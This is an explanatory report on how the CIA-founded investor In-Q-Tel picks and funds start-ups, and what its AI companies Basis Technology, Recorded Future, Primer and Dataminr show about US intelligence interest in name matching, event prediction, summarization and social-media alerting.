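# In-Q-Tel's artificial intelligence companies and what they show about US intelligence priorities

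## How In-Q-Tel chooses and funds AI companies

In-Q-Tel (IQT) is a nonprofit investor that the CIA founded in 1999 to bring commercial technology into US intelligence agencies. It now works for defense agencies as well. It buys small stakes in start-ups and often pays them to adapt their products for an agency. Its best-known investments are Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Keyhole, whose mapping product became Google Earth after Google bought the company. Its AI companies include Basis Technology, Recorded Future and Primer, which analyze text; Dataminr, which detects events in public posts; and Orbital Insight, which detects them in satellite images.

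Much of what the agencies want from AI is secret, so reporters have looked for clues in the companies In-Q-Tel has invested in. The journalist Patrick Tucker (2017) inferred from three investments in machine-learning start-ups that the CIA and other spy agencies wanted to use AI for image recognition, prediction, and natural language processing (software that analyzes or produces human language). Sherwood News' *Inside the CIA's Portfolio* examined the AI companies on In-Q-Tel's website for the same purpose. How reliable such inferences are depends on how In-Q-Tel chooses companies and what its money pays for.

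### Origin and money

In *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, German (2025) credits Sue Gordon, a career CIA officer, with getting In-Q-Tel running. In the late 1990s, the most useful new software was coming out of Silicon Valley, but the government's purchasing rules suited large defense contractors, and small companies could not navigate them. Gordon's solution was an investment fund outside the government that could deal with start-ups on their own terms. Michael Crow, who now chairs the board, recalled that some officials wanted to kill the plan because it bypassed normal procurement.

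In-Q-Tel is legally independent, but its contracts are with governments. It works under a five-year charter and an annual contract, and keeps any investment returns for its own purposes, according to a slide deck from the National Academies. Most of its income is public money. Tax filings in ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* show that in the year to March 2024 it received $103.3 million in contributions, about 95% of its revenue, and spent $141.6 million. Its total assets at the end of that year were $998 million. A year later they were $981 million, according to Civic Intelligence, a site that compiles tax data. The British and Australian governments also pay into a fund for companies outside the United States.

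In-Q-Tel's reserves are large because some investments have paid off, and its net assets grew from about $100 million in 2011 to $931 million in 2023. Even so, Sherwood News calculated that In-Q-Tel would have lost money in 12 of 13 years without government grants. Based on the filings, the exception was the year ending in March 2021.

Steve Bowsher, the chief executive, told German that In-Q-Tel judges itself by "pilots and adoptions", meaning agencies' trials of a product and their lasting use of it. Because these matter more to In-Q-Tel than profit, its deals are better evidence of government interest than those of an ordinary venture fund, which may want only a stake that it can sell at a gain.

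### From an agency's problem to a product in use

A deal can begin with an agency's "problem set", a list of technical challenges. Every agency that works with In-Q-Tel submits one each year, as Bowsher explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Frontline Innovations*, a public discussion of defense technology. New customers join through an agreement with both the CIA and In-Q-Tel. The Army's weapons research center did so in 2025, according to *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation* (Kowal, 2025). The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced a similar agreement in October 2026. Its release, *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), names six areas of interest, including applied AI. In-Q-Tel will search for companies and assess their technology, and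 the department will look for offices willing to bring a product into use.

In-Q-Tel's staff then look into about 1,000 companies a year. Bowsher did not want to depend on the business plans that happened to arrive, so he trained a team of associates to comb magazines, blogs and newsletters and cold-call promising firms. The staff write up what they learn, even about companies they do not fund. One CIA science director told Bowsher that the value of this was "no surprises", because In-Q-Tel had usually briefed the agency on a new technology months before it came up. George Hoyem, In-Q-Tel's head of investments, said in a 2020 interview that it made 50 to 60 investments a year, which would be about one for every 17 to 20 companies examined.

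In-Q-Tel's own engineers and scientists put promising candidates through a long technical examination. They also work out how much a product would have to change before an agency could use it. In 2004 a researcher at the Air Force Institute of Technology interviewed the heads of a dozen companies that had been through the process. One of them, whom German quotes, remembered a group of PhDs who sat in his office for two or three months and asked questions that no commercial customer had ever asked him. In-Q-Tel is small for this amount of work. Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026), which reports a turn toward fewer and larger investments, puts the staff at about 180.

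The terms of a deal are fairly standard. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2024) list two types:

- an equity investment of $250,000 to $500,000, which buys shares and nothing more;
- a strategic investment together with a work program, for up to $3 million in all.

A work program is a paid agreement under which the company adapts or tests its product for a government agency. In-Q-Tel can also lend money or take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. It invests alongside venture capital firms, never takes control, and has a board observer instead of a director. Hoyem's figures from 2020 were somewhat higher, with typical deals of $1 million to $4 million and equity-only deals of about $1 million or less. German estimated from 25 years of tax filings that In-Q-Tel had invested at least $1.8 billion, an average of a little over $2 million for each of the roughly 800 companies it had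 backed by 2025.

During a work program, In-Q-Tel's staff act as go-betweens, since a secret unit has little time to explain itself to a start-up. In-Q-Tel reports on its website that almost half of the programs involve more than one government partner. A pilot that goes badly can still be useful. Altaeros, a company that makes self-flying communications blimps, flew one for observers from In-Q-Tel and an unnamed agency, and it ripped apart in the air. The agency suggested a stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked.

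Bowsher looks for offices that will tolerate an unfinished product and ask for changes. He finds more in the intelligence agencies than in the military, where most buyers want something that works on the first day. For wider military use, In-Q-Tel relies on the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. More than 25 In-Q-Tel companies have gone on to work with that office.

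Hoyem said in 2020 that 70% of In-Q-Tel's investments reached a pilot and that agencies adopted about half. Chris Darby, then chief executive, gave more exact figures in February 2020, in testimony printed in the House Intelligence Committee's *Emerging Technologies and National Security* (2020). He said that 78% of roughly 500 portfolio companies had successfully piloted their technology and that the intelligence community had adopted 57% "of those companies". "Those" most naturally refers to the companies with successful pilots, which would put the adoption rate for the whole portfolio at about 44% (0.78 × 0.57). Hoyem's "half" is less clear, since it gives a rate of about 35% if it refers to the companies with pilots and 50% if it refers to all of them.

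These are In-Q-Tel's own figures, and outsiders cannot check them because agencies rarely disclose which products they use. The rates may also understate the eventual outcome, since companies In-Q-Tel had only just funded in 2020 had not had time to finish a pilot. In-Q-Tel now says on its website that it has moved about 500 technologies into government, but a single company can supply several.

### What a small stake can buy

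In-Q-Tel's money is a minor part of what its companies raise. Charlie Greenbacker, who led its technical work on AI, estimated in 2017 that it supplied about one of every 15 dollars that a start-up had. This fits the 2016 figure of $11 to $15 from commercial investors for each dollar from In-Q-Tel. More recently In-Q-Tel has put the figure at around $40, so the private share seems to have grown as defense technology came into fashion. Paul Kwan of the venture firm General Catalyst values In-Q-Tel's technical vetting as a "stamp of approval", and his firm has several times invested in companies that In-Q-Tel picked early. But the ratio does not show that In-Q-Tel caused the other investments, because a company that attracts its engineers is likely to attract other investors anyway.

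AI companies are a special case because they have many other sources of funding. Greenbacker told Tucker that they did not necessarily need the intelligence community's money. He thought a small sum could still influence them if it funded the right feature at the right time, and the government would then not have to pay for the whole product.

A hypothetical AI company has raised $30 million, and investors value it at $100 million. In-Q-Tel puts in $2 million, which matches Greenbacker's figure of one dollar in 15. Of this, $400,000 buys shares and $1.6 million pays for a work program. The amount for the work program is realistic because, according to Dugan (2021), In-Q-Tel paid the encrypted-messaging company Wickr the same amount for development work.

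The $400,000 buys 0.4% of the company and comes with the observer's seat. The observer has no vote, but In-Q-Tel can use the seat to follow the company's plans and finances and to warn the founders against, for example, an offer of Russian or Chinese money. The $1.6 million pays for a trial with an agency and for engineering work that an ordinary customer might never ask for, such as a version that runs on a classified network.

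The deal does not buy control of the company or a say over its other customers. Over 80% of In-Q-Tel's companies are dual use, meaning that they sell to both commercial customers and the government, and Bowsher says that its investments place no limits on their commercial sales. An agency that likes the pilot has to find its own budget and sign its own contract for the finished product, which the $2 million does not cover. Darby told the House Intelligence Committee that In-Q-Tel "is not a government procurement vehicle". Moving from pilot to contract has been slow enough that the CIA (2026) announced a new purchasing framework in February to speed it up.

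In-Q-Tel often introduces the companies it backs to government customers. Hoyem said that 95% of them had never done business with the federal government. In The Jerusalem Post's *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*, Sven Kruck, of a German drone maker, credited American investors, including In-Q-Tel, with helping the company gain access in Washington and win work with the CIA and the FBI. Bounce Imaging, which makes a throwable camera, had sales of about $1 million a year, mostly to police forces, before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018. Its chief executive expected $15 million in 2025. Both accounts come from satisfied companies, and nobody has published a comparison with similar firms that In-Q-Tel turned down.

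### Why a deal is weak evidence of what agencies want

The public list of investments is incomplete. In-Q-Tel announced its 800th investment in April 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that hundreds remain secret for national security reasons. In-Q-Tel says it announces most of its companies but will never announce some, which it calls common practice among investors. But when it put forward one of its investors, Katie Gray, for an industry award in 2018, it disclosed only three of the 13 deals she had worked on, according to Global Venturing's *George Hoyem, In-Q-Tel (IQT)*. The hidden deals are probably not a random sample, because an agency has the most reason to hide an investment that would reveal a method or a target. The public list may well lean toward products with ordinary commercial uses.

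The list also reflects what other investors chose to fund. Many of the companies had venture backing before In-Q-Tel invested, and In-Q-Tel can only pick from companies that exist, so its portfolio doesn't show needs that no start-up is trying to meet. If venture investors fund many companies that make software to summarize documents, In-Q-Tel will have many of them to choose from, whether or not that is an agency's most pressing problem. Conversely, Darby told Congress in 2020 that venture investors look for patterns that have made money before and ignore technologies outside them, even some that matter to national security.

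Some investments start with In-Q-Tel rather than an agency. The clearest example is biology, which was missing from the annual problem sets. When In-Q-Tel raised the subject, officials agreed it was important but told Bowsher's team it was not their job. In-Q-Tel set up a biology practice anyway, and it is now one of five. "We believe we've been leading our customers", Bowsher told the Council on Foreign Relations. Hoyem said his staff do the same in AI, going back to agencies to point out that a new technique might work better than their current approach to a problem. Such deals reflect In-Q-Tel's forecast of what agencies will need, which the agencies may not share.

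A deal also does not prove that an agency uses the technology. By Darby's figures, more than half of the portfolio had not reached adoption by 2020, and In-Q-Tel makes some investments to monitor new technologies rather than directly to get them adopted. It may therefore buy a $250,000 stake in an AI company only to observe the company's board. A work program is stronger evidence because an agency has to give time to it, and a program backed by several agencies is stronger still. Announcements often leave out which type of deal a company got.

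Personal connections may also help a company get funded. A 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation, summarized in Business Insider's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*, found that nearly half of the 11 trustees who oversee In-Q-Tel had ties to companies it had funded. In at least 17 investments a trustee had some financial stake, and in three cases a trustee sat on the boards of both In-Q-Tel and the company. The rules allowed trustees to recommend a business in which they had an interest, but they had to disclose the interest to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and then stay out of any review or vote.

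In-Q-Tel told the Journal that such conflicts are hard to avoid because it needs people with deep connections in the technology industry to find the best products. This argument has some merit, since a board of outsiders would know fewer founders. But recusal does not undo a recommendation, because the staff still know whose company they are judging. The Journal's numbers do not establish that a trustee's interest decided any deal, and they concern a small part of the portfolio. In-Q-Tel counted about 325 investments at around that time, so 17 would be roughly one in 20.

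## Software that reads text: Basis Technology, Recorded Future and Primer

Intelligence agencies collect far more text than their analysts can read, much of it in foreign languages. Three of In-Q-Tel's companies sell software for this problem. Basis Technology's software finds and matches names, Recorded Future's links names to events and dates, and Primer's writes summaries.

### Basis Technology and the spelling of names

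In-Q-Tel announced on April 12, 2004 that it had signed an investment and development agreement with Basis Technology, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and would license its software (In-Q-Tel, 2004). Neither side disclosed the price, but In-Q-Tel's deals at the time were usually worth $1 million to $3 million, according to Route Fifty's *CIA's In-Q-Tel funds linguistics software maker*. Basis already sold its software, Rosette, to Google, Amazon and other companies that handled text in many languages. Gilman Louie, then In-Q-Tel's chief executive, said this commercial use was why In-Q-Tel was interested.

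One of Rosette's tasks is morphological analysis, which breaks words into their parts. Jonathan Joseph, who ran the project for In-Q-Tel, gave the example of "worked", which the software splits into "work" and "ed" so that a search for either "work" or "worked" can find both. This matters more in Arabic, where "and with the book" is a single written word that a simple search for "book" would miss.

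Another task is entity extraction, which means finding the names of people, places and organizations in text and labeling them by type. In the sentence "Jordan flew to Jordan", the software has to use the surrounding words to tell that the first "Jordan" is a person and the second is a country.

Carl Hoffman, the chief executive of Basis, told Route Fifty that the deal focused on "cross-script name matching", for searching foreign-language documents and watch lists. The name Mohammed shows why this is difficult. Arabic writers normally leave out short vowels, so they write the name with only four letters, equivalent to m, h, m and d. Anyone who writes it in Latin letters has to supply the vowels and decide whether to double the second m. The resulting spellings include Muhammad, Mohammed, Mohamed and Mohamad, which a computer comparing them letter by letter will treat as four different names.

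Name-matching software typically converts names to a common form and scores each pair for similarity. The operator sets the minimum score that counts as a match. A low minimum catches more spellings of the same name but also matches different people with similar names, and no setting can distinguish two men who are both called Mohamed Ali.

Even a small error rate causes a lot of work when few travelers are on a watch list. In an invented example, a million travelers cross a border, ten of them are on a watch list, and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of the rest. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so even if the software catches all ten people on the list, only about one alarm in 100 is correct. A stricter threshold might cut the false-match rate to 0.01%, or about 100 false alarms, but miss two of the ten. Border officers can clear many false alarms by checking a date of birth or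 passport number, but this takes staff time and delays innocent travelers.

The Basis deal is better evidence of what an agency wanted than most In-Q-Tel announcements, because Hoffman named the subject of the development work. The software's later history also fits that purpose. In November 2022 Babel Street, a company near Washington that searches public data for governments and businesses, announced that it would buy Rosette. The sale did not include Basis's other products, such as Autopsy, which investigators use to examine computers.

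Babel Street has since completed the purchase. Rosette's customers in 2022 included the British Home Office, which used it in its border, immigration and citizenship system, according to Homeland Security Today's *Babel Street Completes Rosette Acquisition*. Rosette also gained support for Malay, Indonesian and Tagalog through work with an unnamed country's defense ministry. National criminal justice systems use it to match names, and the company says it has reduced false matches there but gives no error rates. Babel Street now describes its business as "identity intelligence and risk operations", so checking identities has become central to the company.

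### Recorded Future and the claim to predict

Recorded Future collects text from the web and organizes it by who did what, where and when. In-Q-Tel and Google Ventures, Google's investment arm, invested in 2009, soon after the company was founded. In-Q-Tel often announces its deals in press releases, but for this one it only added a brief note to its website the following summer. Shachtman (2010) reported in *Google, CIA Invest in 'Future' of Web Monitoring* that each investor had put in less than $10 million.

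The sums were probably much smaller than that. When the company was two years old, it raised another $12 million from a group that again included In-Q-Tel. This brought its total funding to $20 million, according to Xconomy's *Recorded Future, With New VC Round, Seeks Fortune in Defense and Finance*, so the earlier investors had put in about $8 million altogether. In-Q-Tel's second investment suggests that it still saw a government use for the product.

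The product was meant for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news, websites and social media. An analyst could search by place, period and type of event to find, for example, which world leaders were due to travel to Syria the following week. Christopher Ahlberg, the chief executive, told Shachtman that the company could assemble "real-time dossiers on people". Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, saw no problem with the deal if the contracts and the work were open to the public.

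Kallus (2014), in *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data*, explained how the software worked once it covered more than 300,000 sources in seven languages:

1. Several language-processing programs pick out the people, places and organizations in a document. The system discards doubtful names that do not fit the document's topic.
2. The system looks for events, such as a protest or a company takeover, and links them to the people and organizations involved.
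3. It works out when each event happened or is supposed to happen. To interpret "next summer", it uses the date of publication and the hemisphere. To interpret "5/6", it uses the region's custom for writing dates.
4. It removes events that cannot be true. A report that Marco Polo will travel to China in 2015 fails because the system has a record of Marco Polo's death.

Online workers who checked samples of the results judged the dates correct in 93% of cases in English, 90% in Arabic and 82% in simplified Chinese. For protests reported in English, the extracted event was correct in 84% of cases. These figures don't measure how much the software missed.

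Because the system records future dates, it can build a timeline of future events. MIT Technology Review's *See the Future with a Search* (2010) described a search for the drug company Merck that returned the end dates of its registered drug trials. Recorded Future also calculated a "momentum" score, which measured the strength of online activity around a person, company or event. Ahlberg said that momentum correlated with the volume of market activity. That correlation alone would not be enough for a trader to make money, since heavy trading can accompany a rise or a fall in price.

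Steven Skiena, a computer scientist who had developed similar technology for another start-up, thought Recorded Future was really collecting other people's statements about the future. One of the company's own demonstrations was even less like a prediction, because the company already knew what to look for. After Israel's president accused Hezbollah of having Scud-like missiles, the software found remarks Hezbollah's leader had made a month earlier that seemed to support the charge.

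Kallus, a researcher at MIT, tested prediction more rigorously by using the company's data to forecast significant protests in 18 countries. He counted protests as significant if mainstream coverage of protests over three days was at least 2.875 times the country's average, which happened in about 6% of three-day periods. He trained a model on data from January 2011 to early March 2013 and tested it on the following four months. Each day, the model used recent news and tweets, including mentions of planned protests, to predict whether there would be significant protests over the next three days.

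| Method | Protest periods caught | Quiet periods predicted correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using Recorded Future's data | 75.5% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Assume the coming days will be like today | 27.0% | 93.7% | 60.4% |
| Always predict no protest | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The model clearly did better than the simple rules on average, but it has the same problem as the watch list. Among 1,000 three-day periods, about 60 would contain a significant protest. The model would catch 45 of them and raise about 290 false alarms, so only one warning in seven would be correct. Assuming no change would catch only 16 protests, but about one in five of the warnings would be correct. An agency could adjust the model to give fewer warnings, but it would then miss more protests.

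Some of the successful forecasts were also of events that people had already announced. From June 6, 2013, the model predicted large protests in Egypt around June 30, the anniversary of President Morsi's rise to power. The US secretary of state had also publicly anticipated demonstrations. A protest in Beirut earlier that month better shows what the method can add, because an analyst who reads only English would have missed it. Twitter users called for the protest four days ahead, and an Algerian news site reported it the day before, but Kallus knew of no advance mainstream coverage in any language except Arabic.

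The test has other limits. It covered four months, and it counted press coverage in the company's own database instead of people in the streets. Kallus published the data so that others could check the work, but Recorded Future had an interest in the result and promoted it in a webinar, *How to Surface Intelligence Reported by Open Web Sources*. The evidence suggests that the software can find public plans early and give a rough estimate of risk, but it cannot reveal a plan that nobody has mentioned online.

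Recorded Future became more careful about the word "predictive". In 2014 it asked a writer for The Washington Post to remove a description of it as a "predictive analytics" firm, because it preferred the term "web intelligence". By then it had moved into cyber threat intelligence, meaning information about hackers, their tools and their likely targets. *Temporal Analytics for Predictive Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Truvé, 2016), written by a co-founder, describes how the company adapted its software. It added hacker forums, parts of the dark web and sites where people post stolen data as sources, and extended the software to recognize malware, software flaws and attacks.

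Hackers who want publicity sometimes announce their targets in advance, and software that looks for future dates can find these announcements. On March 31, 2015, the system already showed an attack on Israel that the group Anonymous had planned for April 7. Other forecasts need a statistical model. Truvé cited one that predicted with 83% accuracy whether hackers would exploit a software flaw. But half of the flaws in that data set had been exploited. If the true share were one in 20, only about one in five warnings from a model with the same error rates would be correct.

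In-Q-Tel had backed a tool for following world events, but Recorded Future found its largest market in cybersecurity, where it gained many commercial customers. The private equity firm Insight Partners bought the company for $780 million in 2019, and Mastercard agreed to buy it for $2.65 billion in September 2024. Mastercard completed the purchase that December and planned to combine the company's threat intelligence with its own fraud scoring (Mastercard, 2024). Recorded Future then had more than 1,900 customers in 75 countries, according to GovCon Wire's *Mastercard Closes Recorded Future Acquisition*. In November 2026, Mastercard still described it as a supplier to both businesses and governments (Mastercard, 2026).

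### Primer and machine-written reports

In-Q-Tel (2017) announced its investment in Primer, a San Francisco company, on October 24, 2017. *AI Startup Raises Millions to Digest Intel for Spies, Financiers and Walmart* (Hackett, 2017) reported that Primer had raised $14.7 million in two rounds from In-Q-Tel and several venture firms. In-Q-Tel did not disclose its share, but if it supplied one dollar in 15, as it usually did at the time, it put in about $1 million.

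Agencies were already using Primer's product, but founder Sean Gourley said he did not know which ones because In-Q-Tel managed the relationship. In-Q-Tel's head of AI told Tucker that Primer would help CIA analysts comb through court cases, patent filings and newspapers. In-Q-Tel also joined Primer's $110 million funding round in June 2021, according to MergerLinks' *Addition led a $110m funding round in Primer* (2021).

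Primer's software took in a stream of documents, grouped them by topic and event, and wrote a summary. In a demonstration for Hackett, it turned a long list of headlines about Bitcoin into one page with charts, a timeline and links to the articles. It could handle English, Russian and Chinese. It also ran inside a customer's own data center, which was essential for classified material, as VentureBeat's *Primer uses AI to understand and summarize mountains of text* (2017) noted.

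Gourley wanted the software to write a first draft that an analyst could edit. He told Popular Science that the system would always link back to its original sources (*How artificial intelligence could help spies do their jobs*). These links matter because a program that writes its own sentences can write false ones. Primer taught a neural network to write headlines by training it on millions of public documents paired with their titles, according to Defense One (2020). The network learns what headlines usually look like, but the training doesn't guarantee that a new headline will be true.

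Primer's defense work soon went beyond summaries. Primer (2020) announced a multi-million-dollar contract with the Air Force and Special Operations Command for software to identify suspected disinformation and analyze battlefield events. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Primer's engineers adapted their tools to intercepted Russian radio traffic. The software removed background noise, transcribed and translated the speech, and highlighted important statements, as described in Primer's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter*. Primer later told The Washington Times (2024) that its software could help agencies notice leaks of classified documents sooner.

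#### Checking for invented statements

Primer's researchers had been studying the quality of summaries for some time. *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and colleagues, 2020) compared an automatic score called BLANC with human ratings of five qualities, including factual correctness. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words missing from the original document. With the best settings, it was about as sensitive as a human rater to almost all of these qualities. This result does not show how accurate Primer's own summaries were.

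Primer later built a system to check answers from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Many products reduce invented statements with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and tells the model to answer only from them. Leading models still made errors 5% to 10% of the time, according to Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024). Primer's system splits an answer into separate factual claims, compares each with its cited source, and corrects those that do not match. It checks the claims simultaneously to shorten the wait, according to Primer's *RAG-V divide and conquer with factual claims*.

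A post by Primer distinguishes between "hard" and "soft" errors. In its example, a user asks whether British special forces are operating in Ukraine, and one source reports a Russian allegation that these forces had tried to help Ukrainian troops carry out a landing. An answer in which Ukrainian forces help a British operation contains a hard error, because it changes the claim. A soft error adds something that the source does not state. Primer's example is an answer that describes the "SBS" as Ukraine's special forces. Primer calls this a correct inference, but the SBS is the Special Boat Service, a British unit. A footnote says that the post contains a deliberate mistake for readers to find, and this may be it. Either way, the example shows how easily a plausible addition can mislead someone who does not know the subject.

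All the published accuracy figures for this system come from Primer, and they do not fit together well:

- In September 2024 the company reported that the system cut the error rate in half.
- A month later its new chief executive, Sean Moriarty, gave a rate of 0.3%, against about 10% for many other AI products, in an interview for Ceder (2024), in *Primer AI introduces ‘near-zero hallucination’ update to AI platform*. The company also said that the system caught more than 99% of errors.
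- Primer's *RAG-Verification*, an undated product sheet, gives an error rate of 9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with RAG and 0.3% with Primer's check added. It also advertises a reduction of "as much as 100X".

A fall from 9% to 0.3% is a 30-fold reduction, meaning the system removed about 97% of errors. Primer may have used different tests for its claims, but it has not published enough detail to tell. The company says in a note added to its copy of Ceder's article that it has stopped emphasizing specific percentages.

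Even a perfect check of this kind would pass a false report that the model repeated accurately, because it only compares an answer with its sources. It would also fail to detect that the model had left out the most important document, because it covers only what the answer contains.

#### Competition from general-purpose models

General-purpose language models can now summarize documents without the special training that Primer's early software needed. Primer uses these models itself, as its figures for GPT-4o show. It can still sell the software around the model, including search of a customer's documents, fact-checking and the ability to run on secure networks. According to Primer's *Trusted, reliable AI for U.S. Army’s mission-critical operations*, the company has permission to operate on JWICS, the government's network for top-secret intelligence. It meets the Pentagon's security rules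 for sensitive data below that level by running on a platform from Palantir, which In-Q-Tel also backed.

Larger companies are competing for the same kind of work. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, a $500 million contract to help sift data and support decisions, five times the size of a September 2025 contract (Bloomberg Government, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). Agencies can also use general-purpose models directly.

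Primer is still independent. It raised another $69 million in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Military contractor Primer announces $69M round to build AI*, and its sheet for the Army lists 110 employees, up from about three dozen in 2017. Gourley had hoped to sell to hedge funds, retailers and oil companies, and Walmart was an early customer. The company still mentions large corporate customers, but much of its marketing is now for national security. Primer's *Decision Advantage in the Information Environment*, a 2026 product sheet for special operations forces, offers to detect influence campaigns early. Primer also lists several retired generals and former CIA officials as advisers, along with Sue Gordon, who helped start In-Q-Tel.

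Primer may have moved in this direction because general-purpose models made ordinary summaries cheap, while a secure system for classified documents is harder to replace. But Primer was already winning military contracts in 2020, before ChatGPT, and without its revenue figures it is hard to separate the effect of new competition from that of growing military demand.

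## Software that detects events: Dataminr and Orbital Insight

Dataminr looks for signs of attacks, disasters and unrest in public posts, and Orbital Insight counts objects in satellite images. An agency could use either to learn of events its own staff had not seen. Neither company owned most of the data it relied on, and in 2016 Dataminr's main data supplier cut off Dataminr's intelligence customers.

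### How Dataminr turns posts into alerts

Three former Yale roommates founded Dataminr in New York in 2009. In-Q-Tel's investment became public in April 2016, when The Intercept (2016) published a leaked list of 38 companies that In-Q-Tel had backed without announcing it. The word "Contract" appears beside Dataminr's name and probably refers to a work program. The sum and date of the investment are not public. In-Q-Tel probably invested in 2014 or earlier, because intelligence agencies gained access to Dataminr after the investment and had used it for about two years by May 2016 (Stewart and Maremont, 2016).

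The agencies were interested because the Islamic State was posting propaganda and battlefield positions on Twitter. A CIA deputy director said in 2015 that such posts had real intelligence value when analysts looked at them together. Three other companies on the leaked list also analyzed social media.

Dataminr's software looked for patterns in hundreds of millions of tweets a day, along with traffic data and news wires, as Stewart and Maremont described. It paid particular attention to "clusters" of similar tweets, according to Zarya (2016), in *These Hot Tech Companies Are in the CIA’s Secret Investment Portfolio*. Software of this kind typically works in four steps:

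1. It filters out advertising, spam and old news, and keeps posts that might describe an event.
2. It groups posts that seem to be about the same thing, based on their wording, place and time. "Loud bang near the station" and "smoke coming out of the subway" could go into one group.
3. It scores each group by comparing the number of posts with the normal level for that place and hour, and checks other sources for confirmation.
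4. It sends an alert to the customers who have asked to hear about that area or topic.

The third step involves a choice between speed and certainty. Suppose a neighborhood normally produces two posts about bangs, smoke or sirens every five minutes. If people post independently, ten or more such posts will appear by chance in only about one five-minute period in 21,500. But a service that watches 1,000 neighborhoods checks 288,000 of these periods a day, so if it sent an alert at ten posts, it would raise about 13 false alarms daily. If it waited for 15, it would raise about one every two and a half years, but its real alerts would come later. In practice people copy each other, and a single rumor can produce hundreds of posts, so the software needs other evidence too.

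Dataminr alerted clients to the Paris attacks of November 2015 five minutes after they began and more than 45 minutes before the Associated Press tweeted the news, according to Zarya. The company also said it was ten minutes ahead of the news media on the Brussels attacks of March 2016. These are selected successes, and a buyer would also want to know how many alerts were wrong and how many attacks the software missed.

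### Twitter ends the agencies' access

Dataminr was the only company Twitter allowed to both receive every public tweet in real time and sell the results. Twitter also owned about 5% of Dataminr. When a pilot arranged by In-Q-Tel ended in 2016, Twitter told Dataminr that it did not want the service to continue for intelligence agencies. A senior intelligence official told Stewart and Maremont that Twitter seemed worried about the "optics" of looking too close to intelligence agencies.

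Twitter did not present this as a change of policy. It told Mount (2016, *Twitter Has Cut Off Real-Time Alerts to U.S. Spy Agencies*) that it had never authorized anyone to sell its data to a government or intelligence agency for surveillance, but it would not explain how the agencies had been able to use Dataminr for two years.

The first reports relied on unnamed officials, but in June the CIA's director, John Brennan, publicly told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Dataminr appeared to have been instructed not to serve the intelligence agencies. He did not dispute the press account (Wieczner, 2016, *CIA Director Is ‘Disappointed’ in Twitter and Dataminr*).

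Other customers kept their access, including the Department of Homeland Security, which had a $255,000 contract for news alerts, the World Health Organization, and hedge funds. RT, a news outlet owned by the Russian state, said it was also a client. John Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, called it hypocritical to sell the data to private companies but refuse it to the government. Jameel Jaffer, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), applauded Twitter's decision, according to InformationWeek's *Twitter Blocks US Spy Agencies' Access To Dataminr*.

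Inglis had a point. Twitter's rule depended on how a customer planned to use an alert, which Twitter could not easily check. A newsroom and a spy agency could receive the same alert about a bombing.

Twitter tightened the rule later that year. The ACLU of California had discovered that fusion centers, where federal, state and local officials share intelligence, could use Dataminr. Twitter (2016) confirmed in a letter to the ACLU that December that Dataminr had closed the centers' accounts. Police forces could still receive news alerts. Dataminr added that its government customers could not search old tweets, export data, profile users or do geospatial analysis.

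The agencies lost a product that the senior official called "an extremely valuable tool". The pilot therefore seems to have succeeded, but the agencies could not adopt Dataminr without Twitter's consent. In-Q-Tel's stake in Dataminr did not help, because the data belonged to Twitter. An agency that depends on a start-up may also depend on a larger company with which it has no contract.

### Alerts about protests

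The 2016 restrictions did not stop police from receiving alerts about demonstrations. The journalist Sam Biddle reported in 2020 that police departments had used Dataminr during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and that the alerts included posts about where protesters were gathering. In 2023 Biddle reported that the US Marshals had received alerts about lawful protests for abortion rights. In 2025 he reported that Dataminr had told the Los Angeles police about more than 50 pro-Palestinian demonstrations between October 2023 and April 2024, including about a dozen that had not yet begun.

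Civil liberties groups had anticipated this use. In 2016 the ACLU pointed out that Dataminr advertised its ability to monitor "social and political unrest", and it asked Twitter to clearly prohibit police surveillance. Speaking about all the social media companies on the leaked list, ACLU lawyer Lee Rowland told The Intercept that automated judgments about social media could lead police to target people for their views, race or religion.

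Dataminr replied in 2020 that First Alert, its product for governments, detects breaking news without regard to the race or ethnicity of the people in an area. It also said users could not plot posts on a map or analyze where their authors were. Twitter described the service as news alerts and denied that it was surveillance.

This answers the charge of profiling better than the complaint about protests. Police who know when and where a peaceful march will start can watch the marchers without a map of their tweets. But police also have ordinary reasons to know about large crowds, such as closing roads, and some gatherings turn violent. Dataminr reportedly warned security officials at the US Capitol about worrying posts on January 5, 2021, the day before the riot. The FBI had lost access to Dataminr on the last weekend of 2020, when the contract passed to a competitor, ZeroFox.

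A rule that barred alerts about all political gatherings would therefore have a real drawback. A narrower rule could allow alerts to police only when posts mention violence or an emergency, but the software would then have to distinguish threats from jokes and slogans.

### Dataminr in 2026

Dataminr now sells to the US military on a much larger scale. In August 2026, the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth $317,806,746 after considering eight offers, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. That is about $65 million a year until June 2031. The Air Force had asked for a subscription that draws on many public sources, detects events as they develop and sends alerts by area and topic, according to Harper's (2026) *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology*. This service is close to what the intelligence agencies lost in 2016.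 The program's name begins with "A2", the Air Force's label for intelligence staff, and its purposes include "indications and warnings", an intelligence term for signs of a coming threat.

Dataminr launched First Alert Advanced on the day of the award. Its AI agents look for evidence that supports or adds to a first report, update the description of an event and predict how it may develop over the next few hours. Dataminr bases these predictions on past events, but the announcement included no accuracy figures.

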